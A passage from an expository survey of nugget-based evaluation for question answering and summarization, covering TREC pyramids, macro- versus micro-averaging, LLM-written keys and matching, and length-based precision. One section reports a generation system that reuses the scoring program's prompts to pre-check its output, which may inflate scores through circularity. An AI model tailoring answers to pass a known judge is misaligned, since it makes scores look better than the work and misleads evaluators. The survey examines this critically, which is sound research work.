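The weights add up to 3.9. An answer that mentions only the volunteers and the research has a recall of 0.3/3.9, or about 8%, up from zero under the original labels. This is the improvement Lin and Demner-Fushman wanted. But the recall of an answer with all four vital nuggets falls from 100% to 3.4/3.9, or 87%, because it omits facts that the original assessor thought unnecessary. The weights make it easier to rank answers, but they also make it harder to tell whether an answer contains enough.

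On the data from all three years, rankings from the ten-assessor pyramid agreed better with each individual's rankings than the official labels had, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. Some of that improvement was guaranteed, because every individual's labels were part of the pyramid. The number of questions with a median score of zero also fell, to 17 for 2003, 23 for 2004 and 27 for 2005, which is more convincing. Adding a second assessor significantly improved agreement and adding more did not, but the number of zero medians kept falling until there were about five assessors. Lin and Demner-Fushman therefore recommend using about five.

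These assessors had a much easier job than the writers of model summaries. They made snap judgments from the list alone, without seeing the documents or any answers. As a result, they could not give weight to a fact that the first assessor had left off the list.

NIST tried the method at full scale in 2006. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, report that eight assessors supplied nine sets of labels for 75 questions, which took each assessor a couple of hours. The 59 submitted runs form 1,711 pairs, of which 557 (33%) differed significantly with one assessor's labels and 617 (36%) with the pyramid. In 16.4% of cases, an answer that had scored zero with one assessor's labels scored above zero with the pyramid. These gains are useful but modest. The average scores of runs hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.987 between the two methods.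 The correlation for individual questions was 0.870.

Eight people produced nine sets of labels because the assessor who had written each nugget list labelled it again later. The table shows six nuggets about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward.

| Nugget | Author's first label | Author's later label | Others choosing vital (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married in St George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | vital | 4 |
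| Long courtship | vital | okay | 2 |
| Queen gave the couple their titles | okay | okay | 4 |
| Queen was delighted with the match | okay | okay | 3 |
| Edward's siblings' marriages all ended in divorce | okay | okay | 2 |
| Edward had William made to look more cheerful in a photo | okay | okay | 0 |

The author changed their mind about the courtship. On these six nuggets, an answer that mentioned only the courtship would have had a recall of 1/2 with the first labels and 0 with the later ones. The quick pace of the labelling may partly explain the change, and one example can't show how often people contradict themselves. But people clearly disagreed with each other in every row except the last. No nugget was vital to everyone. The chapel was vital in only six of the nine sets of labels, but it still gets the full weight of 1 in the pyramid because it has the most votes for this question.

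### Whether importance belongs to the fact or to the person asking

The wedding list deliberately leaves out the bride's name because an earlier question had already asked for it. In TREC 2006, each series of questions was about one target and ended with an item called "Other", which Dang and Lin paraphrase as "Tell me interesting things about X that I haven't already explicitly asked about." Earlier questions in this series had asked when Edward got engaged, whom he married, where the couple honeymooned, his place in line to the throne, his occupation, how many people watched on television and who attended.

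For "Other", a nugget had to be interesting in the assessor's opinion and could not be part of an earlier question or its answer. The name of Edward's bride would surely be vital in a general account of the wedding, but it earned no credit here because an earlier question had asked for it. The same list applied to all systems, so the name was excluded even for a system that had answered that question wrongly. Dang and colleagues observe that this rule made "Other" questions harder than the stand-alone definition questions of 2003. It also shows that a fact can be required at one point in an exchange and surplus later, as Grice's maxim would predict.

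If the same fact can be vital or useless depending on what someone has asked, it is odd to give the fact a weight of its own. Dang and Lin raise a related objection to nugget pyramids: the weights describe a "mythical average user" whose opinion may match nobody's. They suggest an alternative. Score the answer separately with each assessor's labels, then average the scores:

F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

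Here F₁ is the answer's F-score according to the first assessor, and N is the number of assessors. They call this macro-averaging, and they call the pyramid micro-averaging because it combines the assessors' opinions on each nugget. Micro-averaging assumes that some facts are interesting in themselves, while macro-averaging assumes only that particular people want particular facts.

Macro-averaging and a pyramid can give different results. For example, one library visitor wants to know only when the library closes, while another wants to know when it opens, whether a card is necessary and whether cards are free. An answer that gives only the closing time satisfies the first visitor completely and the second not at all, so its macro-averaged recall is 1/2. In a pyramid built from the same two people, all four nuggets have equal weight, so recall is 1/4. The pyramid weights each vital label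 equally, which gives a person who wants many things more influence on the score, whereas macro-averaging weights each person equally.

The choice made almost no difference on the TREC 2006 answers. Scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.985 for individual questions and 0.996 for runs. Dang and Lin conclude that evaluators can keep the pyramid, whose weights are useful to developers training systems, and still stay close to the judgments of real people.

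That seems reasonable for TREC, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The TREC assessors represented the same imagined person, whom Dang and colleagues describe as an average reader of US newspapers with an open-ended interest in the target. They differed more in taste than in need. People who ask the same question for different purposes, like the two visitors, could make the methods' results differ much more, and the TREC data can't show how much.

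A more recent method puts both views into one number. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the query and again for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they compute

importance = α · relevance + β · salience

and use the result as the weight in a recall formula of the same form as Lin and Demner-Fushman's. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and someone asks when the library opens. The fact that it was founded in 1911 might get the lowest rating for relevance and the highest for salience. Its importance would then be 0.5, the same as for a fact with middling ratings on both. An answer would lose recall for leaving out the founding date, although the visitor has no use for it. Setting β to 0 would prevent this, at the price of relying entirely on the model's reading of what the question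 is for.

### A language model's label

Language models now often do the labelling. In the 2024 TREC task, Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to 30 nuggets per question and then label them as vital or okay, ten at a time. The definitions of these labels were nearly the same as those TREC's assessors had used since 2003. The researchers sorted the nuggets by importance and kept the first 20.

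The model labelled nuggets vital more often than people did. On 36 questions, NIST assessors who edited the automatic lists labelled 61% of their nuggets vital, and the model labelled 66% of its own. On another 20 questions, where assessors wrote their lists from scratch, the figures were 59% and 70%. The model's lists were also longer, so they contained about 12 or 13 vital nuggets per question, compared with 8 or 9 on the human lists. An answer graded against a model-made list therefore has to include roughly 50% more vital facts. Cutting the lists to 20 nuggets explains part of the gap in percentages, because it mostly removed okay nuggets, but it can't explain the gap in the number of vital ones.

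Questions with a single answer show the problem more clearly. Wanner and colleagues used the same software to write nuggets for thousands of questions. Even for questions that call for one piece of information, it wrote an average of 3.1 vital nuggets and 9 okay ones. Some of the extra vital nuggets may restate or refine the answer. If the rest are background, a reply of "eight" to the earlier question about the number of planets could be complete and still have low coverage.

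In the same study, a model also labeled each claim within an answer as vital, okay or less important. Long answers to single-answer questions contained 4.3 vital claims on average. After a model deleted the most important piece of information from each answer, the remaining text still contained 3.6. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but the labeling model still seems to have counted much more than the requested fact as vital, perhaps because a model that has to sort a list of claims will call the best of them vital whether or not any of them answers the question.

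Models can also replace the human writers in a pyramid. *MAD-Fact* (2025) collects reference answers from several language models, splits them into atomic claims and merges equivalent claims. A claim that appears in f of the G answers goes into layer G − f + 1, so claims that appear in every answer go into layer 1, the top layer. Agreement between people who summarised independently is fair evidence that a claim is important, but agreement between models is weaker evidence because models trained on much the same text may share tendencies, such as adding the same background.

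In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) calls this kind of problem circularity. When similar models write the answers and set the standard, a high score may mean only that an answer resembles what a language model would write. Having people correct a model's list only partly solves this, because people who see the machine's proposal first tend to accept it. Pradeep and colleagues found that NIST's assessors spent about an hour per question editing a list, against about two and a half hours writing one from scratch, and they take the hour as a sign that nobody was merely approving the draft. But careful editors may still miss what the draft lacks. Scores from the fully automatic method agreed better with scores from edited lists than with scores from handwritten ones (Kendall correlations of 0.83 and 0.73, each on 20 questions), and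 Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring on the draft could be one reason. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of questions were different.

Dietz's own design reverses the order. An expert reads anonymised answers in random order, highlights or notes the information that matters, and marks it "must have", "should have" or "avoid". A model then rephrases the note as a question and looks for matches. The "avoid" label covers information that is wrong, off-topic or otherwise unwanted, so an evaluator can add some kinds of surplus to the key in advance and penalise them directly, but only those the expert foresaw. The tool is a prototype, and the paper argues for its design without testing whether it produces better keys.

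### The documents behind the key

Somebody decides which documents a nugget may come from before anyone labels the nugget. The 2024 and 2025 TREC tasks tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from what the search finds. The 2024 collection had 113 million passages. Assessors can judge only a small pool of the passages that the systems retrieved, and the nuggets come from passages in that pool graded at least 1 ("related").

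This threshold is low enough that passages answering no part of the question can supply nuggets. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, explain that the 2025 questions were several sentences long, so the organisers broke each one into parts called sub-narratives. One question about sport and society had parts such as athletes' pay, inclusion and business. A passage gets grade 2 for covering one part, 3 for two or three parts, and 4 for four or more. Grade 1 is for general information that doesn't answer any part. The vital and okay labels must therefore prevent grade 1 material from becoming a requirement.

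Language models also graded passages, and their prompt included an unusual instruction to lower the grade by 1 if a passage contained some information irrelevant to the question, and by 2 if it contained a lot. The scale Upadhyay and colleagues describe for human assessors has no such deduction. The deduction penalises surplus information in the source documents, which does not harm readers of the answer.

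The deduction can also keep needed facts out of the key. A passage that covers one part of the question well but includes a lot of unrelated text drops from 2 to 0. Such passages are probably common, because the collection's software split documents with a sliding window that ignores topic boundaries. The deduction also makes the grades ambiguous, since a 2 may mean that a passage covers one part without extra material, or two or three parts with some.

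Who grades the passages affects the final scores. Upadhyay and colleagues compared automatic scores for coverage of vital nuggets with scores from a procedure in which NIST assessors graded the passages, edited the nuggets and did the matching. Agreement was weakest when models did everything and improved when the assessors graded the passages and models did the rest. The choice of grader mattered less for the share of sub-narratives covered.

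Suppose the library is closing early this Saturday for repairs, and the only notice is in a passage that no system retrieved or that the grader rejected. The early closing can't become a nugget unless somebody adds it by hand. An answer that omits it can still have full coverage, because coverage is measured only against the required facts the evaluators found, even though a visitor who relies on that answer could arrive after the library has closed. An answer that mentions the early closing gets no credit for it, and the warning counts as surplus if the score also penalises length or extra facts.

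There are some safeguards. The early TREC assessors added facts from their own searches, and NIST's editors may add nuggets, although they work from the same graded documents. An editor would at least notice a gap if a sub-narrative had no nuggets. Dietz recommends checking that low-ranked systems do leave out useful information, in case the key is missing something their answers contain.

### Questions drawn from preferences between answers

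*Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a short key meant to separate the best current systems, without using graded documents or importance labels. The key comes from comparisons between the systems' answers. A language model compares each answer with answers from four other systems and picks the better of each pair. The method then ranks the answers by wins minus losses. Starting with the strongest pairs, the model writes questions that the winner addresses much better than the loser. It reuses earlier questions where it can and adds at most one new question per pair, until there are 20 questions or it has gone through 100 pairs.

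For a report on rising demand for avocados, the first questions were what percentage of Mexico's suitable growing area could be lost by 2050, how much carbon dioxide is emitted by transporting a kilogram of avocados, and how many litres of water one avocado takes in Morocco. A good report could easily leave out the Morocco figure, which is on the key because some strong answer included it and a weaker one didn't.

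Dietz and colleagues tested the method on three TREC tasks from 2025, comparing its system rankings with NIST's manual ones. It gave the best match for coverage of sub-narratives, but a combination of several kinds of question did better for coverage of vital nuggets. Questions that a model wrote from the query alone were surprisingly competitive on two of the three tasks. Starting from the strongest answers worked better than starting from random ones.

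This approach is efficient for ranking systems, and the researchers say they want a key that discriminates and needn't be exhaustive. But it is a poor guide to whether an answer is sufficient. If every answer to the library question gives the opening time, that fact doesn't separate winners from losers, so the key omits it even though it is the most necessary one. Meanwhile, extra detail that leads the model to favor an answer can become a requirement. The best results for sub-narratives also came from scoring each answer by its highest grade on any single question, so an answer that handles one of the 20 questions perfectly gets full marks, whatever it leaves out.

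## How units are found in an answer

An evaluator with a finished key has to decide which of its units each answer expresses. The library key lists "closes at 4", but an answer may express this as "until four in the afternoon" or "open for six hours from 10". At first, people made all these decisions. Programs that compared words came into use in the mid-2000s, and language models now do much of the matching.

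### Matching by people

TREC's assessors matched answers to nuggets by meaning, whatever the wording, which Dang and Lin call a conceptual match. The assessor who had written the nuggets also did the matching, so some descriptions were only shorthand notes to jog the writer's memory. If several passages matched a nugget, the assessor marked the best one and ignored the rest. One sentence could also match several nuggets. Lin and Demner-Fushman's *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* reproduces a sentence about the Cassini space probe that matched three nuggets: sending the Huygens probe to Saturn's moon Titan, parachuting instruments to its surface, and oceans of ethane there.

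Pyramid annotators read each sentence of a summary in context and select the words that express each SCU. One of the six sentences about Lopez mentions his recruitment but not his new employer, so the annotators identified the employer as VW from the rest of that summary.

In the 2005 DUC evaluation, two people independently annotated the same 27 summaries for each of six topics. They had no training and little time. Nenkova and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. Alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, so annotators often disagreed about which facts a summary contained. Yet their scores for the same summary differed by only about 0.06 on average, which is small enough to count as a tie.

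Two annotators can give a summary the same score even when they find different SCUs in it, because one SCU of weight 4 adds as much as two of weight 2. On the topic with the lowest alpha, the two annotators' scores correlated at over 0.9, while on the topic with the highest alpha they correlated at about 0.8. A summary's score is therefore easier to reproduce than a list of the facts it leaves out.

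People also disagree with themselves when they judge the same answer twice. In *Intra-assessor consistency in question answering*, Ruthven, Azzopardi and colleagues (2007) describe how they submitted the same 137 answers twice to a TREC 2006 task on complex questions, without realising that the assessors would have to judge both sets. The assessors found similar numbers of nuggets in the two sets, 86 and 89, but they judged about 13% of the nuggets present in one set and absent in the other.

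To measure consistency, the researchers divided the number of nuggets found both times by the number found at least once. Consistency averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 across assessors. It also seemed to depend on the type of question. It was 0.97 for questions about evidence that goods had moved from one place to another, but only 0.54 for questions about someone's position on an issue. These two figures are rough because there were only six questions of each type. The nuggets that assessors missed tended to be more abstract. Lin and Zhang (2007), in *Deconstructing nuggets*, used double judgments from the same task to simulate assessors' behaviour and estimate how much it makes scores vary.

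A single changed decision can greatly affect recall. According to Lin and Demner-Fushman, TREC keys from 2003 to 2005 averaged about four vital nuggets per question. With four, missing one lowers recall by 25 percentage points.

### Matching by shared words

Assessors wrote a key once but had to match it against every run, so matching took most of the effort in these evaluations. To find out whether a change had improved their system, developers had to wait for the next yearly TREC or do their own, less accurate matching. Lin and Demner-Fushman's program, POURPRE, offered a quicker check, which counts the words that a nugget's description shares with a passage of the answer and gives partial credit if the overlap passes a threshold.

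Their paper lists four borderline cases. The last column of the table is a plain count of shared words, ignoring the possessive in "Dole's".

| Subject | Nugget | Wording in the answer | Nugget's words shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Sharpton | Harlem civil rights leader | New York civil rights activist | 2 of 4 |
| Ari Fleischer | Elizabeth Dole's Press Secretary | spokesman for … Elizabeth Dole | 2 of 4 |
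| Shingles | topical capsaicin relieves pain of shingles | Epilepsy drug relieves pain from … shingles | 3 of 6 |
| Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae is sibling of Freddie Mac | both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the quasi-governmental agencies | 4 of 7 |

The Fleischer answer seems to deserve credit, because a spokesman and a press secretary do much the same job. The shingles answer doesn't, because it is about a different drug. Each answer contains exactly half of its nugget's words, so counting shared words can't separate them. One version of POURPRE gives rare words more weight, so the missing "capsaicin" would count for more, but weighting can't show that two different words mean the same thing.

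*Nuggeteer* (Marton and Radul, 2006) describes a program that makes a yes-or-no decision about each nugget, as assessors do. The program compares single words and short sequences of words, and gives less weight to any that occur in several nuggets for the same question. If an assessor has already judged an identical passage, the program reuses that judgment.

Both programs ranked systems fairly well. The best version of POURPRE had Kendall correlations of 0.89, 0.83 and 0.71 with the official rankings for 2003, 2004 and 2005, and Nuggeteer had correlations of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86. Marton and Radul warn against reading much into the differences, because the researchers had tuned both programs' thresholds to the test data. Nuggeteer's individual decisions were less reliable, with F-measures of 0.68 for 2003, 0.73 for 2004 and 0.87 for 2005 when compared with the assessors' decisions.

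In one experiment, Marton and Radul had the program compare new answers with earlier ones that assessors had accepted. One nugget was that the composer Aaron Copland was born in Brooklyn in 1900, and an accepted answer mentioned music "composed by a Brooklyn-born Jew of Russian lineage". Another answer had the same sentence but broke off after "composed by a". The program wrongly accepted it because so many words matched, although the fact was missing. Marton and Radul also expect such programs to undervalue correct answers in unfamiliar wording.

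### Matching by language model

A language model can recognise a fact even when the answer and the key share no words. For the 2024 TREC task, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, an answer and up to ten nuggets at a time from the key that GPT-4o had built. The model labelled each nugget "support" if the answer fully captured it, "partial support" if the answer captured part of it, and "no support" otherwise. NIST's assessors used the same three labels and didn't see the model's output.

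The running example is a search query about how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, the exchange of slaves and goods between Africa, the Americas and Europe. GPT-4o wrote the answer and also assigned the labels. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints the answer in full. The table shows five of the labels next to the closest wording in the answer.

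| Nugget about African rulers | GPT-4o's label | Closest wording in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Captured and sold slaves to Europeans (vital) | support | "capturing and supplying slaves to European traders" |
| Waged wars to capture more slaves (vital) | no support | weapons gave them "military and political advantages over their rivals" |
| Exchanged slaves for firearms (vital) | partial support | "exchanged captives for European goods, which were often luxury items or weapons" |
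| Were crucial for the trade's scale (vital) | support | "crucial for the success and expansion of the transatlantic slave trade" |
| Increased internal slavery through the trade (okay) | partial support | "the growth of states based on slavery" |

The label for firearms looks too strict. The answer describes rulers exchanging captives for weapons, and elsewhere it lists guns among the goods they received. Because the task's main score gives credit only for full support, the answer gets credit for two of these four vital nuggets, or 50%, when it arguably deserves three, or 75%.

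This strictness was typical of GPT-4o in 2024. The next table shows how often assessors and the model chose each label when matching the same nuggets, on 36 questions with edited keys and 20 with handwritten ones.

| Key | Matched by | Support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| Edited | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Handwritten | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
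| Handwritten | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

Assessors rarely used the middle label, while GPT-4o used it for nearly a fifth of its decisions. Assessors agreed with about nine in ten of GPT-4o's "support" labels, but GPT-4o gave that label to only about two-thirds of the facts that assessors found fully supported. Its "support" label is therefore good evidence that a fact is in the answer, but the lack of that label is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing. Pradeep and colleagues point out that another model or prompt might give different results, and that they don't know how often two assessors would have disagreed.

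The bias was reversed in the 2025 task, which had longer questions and for which Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to do the matching. For 20 runs on 22 questions, the model and the assessors matched the same answers to the same edited nuggets. Every run scored higher with the model's matching, and the average share of vital nuggets with full support rose from about 0.25 with the assessors' matching to 0.34 with the model's. Both the model and the questions had changed since 2024, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

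### Why rankings are more reliable than single scores

Despite these differences, people and models rank systems in much the same order. In the 2024 data, rankings from the fully automatic method had a Kendall correlation of 0.887 with rankings based on human-edited keys and human matching. If there are no ties, this means the two methods order about 6% of pairs of runs differently. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the answers to one question at a time, the average correlation was only 0.490, so about a quarter of pairs were ordered differently. When the model matched answers to the human-edited key, the correlation rose to 0.662, and the share fell to about one pair in six. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic method isn't adequate for diagnosing errors in individual answers.

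In the 2025 data too, scores for vital nuggets agreed best with those from the fully human procedure when people edited the key and the model did only the matching.

Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose matching errors typically move an answer's coverage up or down by 0.2, independently across questions. The typical error in a run's average over n questions is then 0.2/√n, or about 0.04 for 22 questions and 0.03 for 56. Two systems whose true averages differ by 0.15 will almost always come out in the right order, even though the score for any one answer could easily be wrong by more than that.

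Averaging over more questions doesn't remove consistent errors, but they may not affect the ranking. If a lenient matcher adds 0.09 to every run's score, the order stays the same, though the scores make the answers look more complete than they are. In 2025, however, the increases were uneven. One run's score rose from 0.30 to 0.46, which moved it from sixth to third among the 20 runs.

Averages are also misleading when a matcher's errors favour particular systems. For example, a program that compares words will consistently score a system that copies phrases from the key's source documents higher than one that rewords the same facts.

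### Implied, half-stated, hedged and contradicted facts

Some disagreements come from rules that don't settle hard cases. TREC's rule requires a match in meaning, and Pradeep and colleagues add that matching takes "understanding, inference, and reasoning". This allows an implied fact to count but doesn't specify how much inference is acceptable. In their prompt, they ask the model whether the answer "captures" a nugget without defining the word. They also tell it to return only labels, so nobody can check afterwards whether a match relied on an explicit statement or an inference.

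Other nuggets in the triangle-trade key show how much this matters. One is that African rulers grew wealthy from the slave trade. The answer calls the trade "highly profitable for African rulers", which means nearly the same thing. Another is that these rulers traded slaves for textiles and ironware. The answer mentions only "a variety of European goods". A reader who already knows what Europeans exported might think of textiles, but one who doesn't can't learn it from this answer.

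A sensible test is whether the intended reader could work out the fact from the answer. For example, "You only need a card to borrow books" tells a library visitor that they don't need a card to enter, so it should match the nugget for that fact. The test is hard to apply because the person or model doing the matching can see the nugget and can easily read it into vague wording. Even so, refusing credit for all implied facts would be worse for measuring quantity, because the scores would reward longer answers that spell out what readers could work out themselves.

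Splitting a nugget handles some half-stated facts, such as an opening time without a closing time, but it doesn't help when the answer is vague. For example, the triangle-trade key has a nugget about transporting captives to slave forts on the coast, and the answer mentions the coast but not the forts. Whether that is enough depends on whether the reader needs to know about the forts. The partial label records this doubt, but a strict score counts the whole fact as missing.

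Annotators seem to have overlooked hedging in at least some cases. One of the sentences that counted towards the SCU "Lopez left GM for VW" refers to his "alleged recruitment". In the Cassini sentence, instruments land on Titan "to see if it holds oceans of ethane", and the assessor credited the sentence with the nugget about oceans. That nugget was a brief note, so its writer may have meant the search for oceans rather than their existence. Neither TREC's rule nor the prompt for GPT-4o covers certainty. "The library may close at 4" could therefore earn the same credit as "The library closes at 4", although the visitor would still need to check after reading the first.

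Contradictions are a more serious gap. Suppose an answer says at the start that the library closes at 4 and at the end that it closes at 5. An assessor who follows TREC's rule looks for the best match, finds the correct time and marks the nugget. The wrong time matches nothing in the key, so it isn't recorded. The prompt has no instruction for this case either. The answer can therefore have full coverage even though the visitor still doesn't know when the library closes.

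An answer can qualify a nugget without contradicting it. The triangle-trade answer mentions that some rulers opposed the trade or refused to take part, but it still supports the nugget that African rulers captured and sold slaves, because the nugget can be true even if some rulers did not. An evaluator could settle most of these cases in advance by writing rules for inferences, hedges and conflicting statements.

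### Answers built for the matcher

Systems can also use an evaluator's methods to write their answers. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Crucible. A language model reads the retrieved documents and writes nuggets as questions with answers. Crucible keeps the 20 best nuggets and searches the documents for passages that answer each one. The model condenses each passage into one sentence, and the best sentence for each nugget goes into the report.

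An optional further step in Crucible checks whether each sentence covers its nugget and whether the cited passage supports the sentence. This step uses prompts from AutoArgue, the program that later scores the report, so the selected sentences have already passed a version of the test. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and that they worked closely with AutoArgue's developers. They therefore tested Crucible with and without the check on a 2024 TREC task for which people had prepared the scoring nuggets.

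With the check, the share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 0.595 to 0.932. The researchers think it quite possible that circularity explains such near-perfect scores, since the same program did both the checking and the scoring. After inspecting the output, they also believe that the check selected passages with clearer support, which would help readers. Both explanations may be partly right, and that program's scores can't show how much each contributed.

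The check, which reused the judge's prompts, did not improve coverage of the human-prepared nuggets, the measure closest to sufficiency. Coverage was 0.584 without the check and 0.562 with it. Even without the check, Crucible covered more than the best system from the original 2024 task, which scored 0.508. Planning a report around likely questions may well make it more complete. But a model can also match nuggets more easily when each has its own self-contained sentence, and AutoArgue may have missed facts that other systems implied or spread over several sentences. Having people match the nuggets to the same reports would show how much of Crucible's lead comes from the form of its reports.

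The TREC data offer two limited checks on whether models favour their own work. In 2024, GPT-4o's matching agreed with the assessors' about as well when a model had drafted the nuggets as when people had written them from scratch, so machine-drafted nuggets had no obvious advantage at this step. In 2025, three of the 20 runs that assessors also matched had GPT-4.1 in their names. These three scored 0.07 to 0.11 higher with GPT-4.1's matching than with the assessors', and the average difference for all 20 was 0.09, so there was no sign of favouritism. But three runs are very few, and other runs may have used the same model without naming it. The assessors also matched only two of the six runs that scored 0.48 or more with GPT-4.1's matching, and two of the four they didn't match had GPT-4.1 in their names.

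## Turning matches into scores for coverage and surplus

After matching, an evaluator knows which units of the key an answer expresses, which is enough to compute coverage. Measuring surplus also requires counting whatever the answer contains beyond the key, and people turned out to be bad at this in both summarization and question answering.

### The original and modified pyramid scores

Nenkova and colleagues define two scores for a summary. Both begin with D, the total weight of the SCUs that the summary expresses, where information outside the pyramid has a weight of zero. Both then divide D by the weight of an ideal summary:

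score = D / Max(X)

Max(X) is the weight of an ideal summary of X units, chosen from the top tier down. The original score sets X to the number of units in the summary being evaluated, including units outside the pyramid. The modified score sets X to the average number of SCUs in the model summaries.

For example, a pyramid built from four model summaries might have two SCUs of weight 4, four of weight 3 and six of weight 2. The weights add up to 32, so the model summaries average 8 SCUs each. An ideal summary with 8 SCUs has both SCUs of weight 4, all four of weight 3 and two of weight 2, for a total weight of 24.

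| Summary | D | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SCUs of weight 4 and two of weight 3 | 14 | 14/14 = 1.00 | 14/24 = 0.58 |
| The same, plus six units outside the pyramid | 14 | 14/28 = 0.50 | 14/24 = 0.58 |
| One SCU of weight 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/24 = 0.17 |
| All twelve SCUs | 32 | 32/32 = 1.00 | 32/24 = 1.33 |

In the second row, the six extra units raise X from 4 to 10 in the original score, so Max rises from 14 to 28 and the score halves. In the modified score, X stays at 8, so the extra units make no difference. Nenkova and colleagues compare the original score to precision and the modified score to recall. The original score can't measure sufficiency, because a summary with one top unit gets full marks despite omitting nearly everything, as in the third row. The modified score can exceed 1, as in the last row, but Nenkova and colleagues report that this never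 happens in practice, because even people include some lightweight SCUs before they have used all the heavier ones.

The original score can also be low for reasons other than surplus. A summary with four SCUs of weight 2 scores 8/14, or 0.57, even though all four are in the pyramid, because heavier ones were available. The penalty for extra units is also limited. This pyramid has only 12 SCUs, so Max can't exceed 32, and the padded summary's score can't fall below 14/32, or 0.44, however many extra units it adds. The DUC pyramids were far too large for this to matter in a 250-word summary, but an answer scored against a short list of nuggets would reach the limit quickly. Nenkova and colleagues mention unweighted precision, a cleaner measure, which would give the padded summary 4/10.

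All of these measures of surplus require someone to count the units that match nothing. The 2005 DUC evaluation used both pyramid scores, but Passonneau and colleagues decided in advance to use only the modified score in 2006. They had guidelines for dividing unmatched text into units, but found that the count became less reliable as the amount of such text grew, which made the original score least reliable for the summaries with the most surplus.

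In the worked case, one annotator might divide the extra material into three units instead of six, and another into eight. The same summary's original score would then be 14/22 (0.64) with three units or 14/32 (0.44) with eight. Nenkova and colleagues treat scores within 0.06 of each other as equal, and this difference is more than three times that.

The modified score needs no such count, so annotators could stop once they had found every SCU in a summary. In the 2005 data, it was also less sensitive to annotators' errors, separated systems better and agreed more closely with people's ratings of how well the summaries responded to the request.

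Dropping the original score probably did DUC little harm at the time. Every summary had the same length limit, so padding left less room for SCUs. Omission was also a much bigger problem than surplus, since even the two best systems in 2006 had an average modified score of only 0.24.

The modified score, though, was a coarse measure of whether a summary contained enough information. Assessors separately rated each summary's content on five levels. The modified score averaged 0.13 at the lowest level and 0.20, 0.22 and 0.22 at the top three. The top three averages each differed significantly from the lowest level's, but not from one another.

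### A length allowance in place of precision

Voorhees met the same problem in a trial before her pilot on definition questions. She shows why assessors couldn't list everything in an answer by asking how many concepts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", a phrase from a system's answer about the actor Christopher Reeve. A reader might count one fact, that Reeve is in a film, or count separate facts for the day, the network, the title and that the film is a remake.

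Recall alone was too easy to game, so Voorhees used length as a substitute for precision, as researchers had done in summarization evaluation. She reasoned that people would prefer the shorter of two definitions containing the same concepts.

The official TREC score, as Lin and Demner-Fushman set it out, works as follows. Let r be the number of vital nuggets in the answer, a the number of okay nuggets in the answer, V the number of vital nuggets in the key, and L the answer's length in characters without spaces. Then

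R = r / V

allowance = 100 × (r + a)

P = 1 if L is within the allowance; otherwise P = 1 − (L − allowance) / L

The final score combines P and R in the F-measure, where β sets the weight of recall. For an answer over the limit, P simplifies to the allowance divided by the length, so an answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5. TREC set β to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in 2004 and 2005, and the choice of β can change which systems rank first.

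Voorhees's example shows how much unmatched text the allowance permits. The key for Reeve has six nuggets, and the three vital ones cover his being an actor, his accident and his treatment. The system's answer contains two vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so its recall is 2/3 and its allowance is 300 characters. The whole answer is only about 170 characters long, so its precision is 1, even though it includes the line about "Rear Window" and the fragment "the name attraction", which match nothing in the key.

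TREC wanted to neither reward nor punish answers for including okay nuggets. Recall leaves these nuggets out, so an answer loses nothing by omitting them. Including one takes up characters, which would count against the answer if only vital nuggets added to its length allowance. Each okay nugget in an answer therefore adds 100 characters to the allowance, the same as a vital one.

This makes okay nuggets neutral for answers within their allowance, but adding one can raise the score of an answer that is already too long. Answer B to the library question has 500 characters, three vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so its allowance is 400 and its precision is 0.8. If the okay nugget takes up 50 characters, deleting it would leave 450 characters and an allowance of 300, and precision would fall to 0.67.

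With β at 3, the library answers score as follows:

| Answer | Recall | Allowance | Characters | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (concise) | 1.0 | 300 | 62 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B (four facts outside the key) | 1.0 | 400 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| C (every nugget three times) | 1.0 | 300 | 240 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

C gets the same score as A despite its repetition. A could add 238 characters of any text, nearly four times its present length, without lowering its score. B exceeds its allowance, but with β at 3 the penalty is only about 0.02.

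Omissions lower the score far more than excess length does. A concise answer with two of the three vital nuggets has an F of 0.69, and an answer with all three would score that low only if it reached 1,650 characters, more than five times its allowance. Voorhees calls length a crude approximation to precision and gives this as one reason for weighting recall so heavily.

Lin and Demner-Fushman did not change the length allowance when they replaced the vital and okay labels with weights from several assessors. Each matched nugget still adds 100 characters to it, whatever the nugget's weight. In their AARP example, the fact that the organisation shortened its name has a weight of zero, but an answer that includes it can be 100 characters longer without penalty.

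### Recall variants and the 400-word limit

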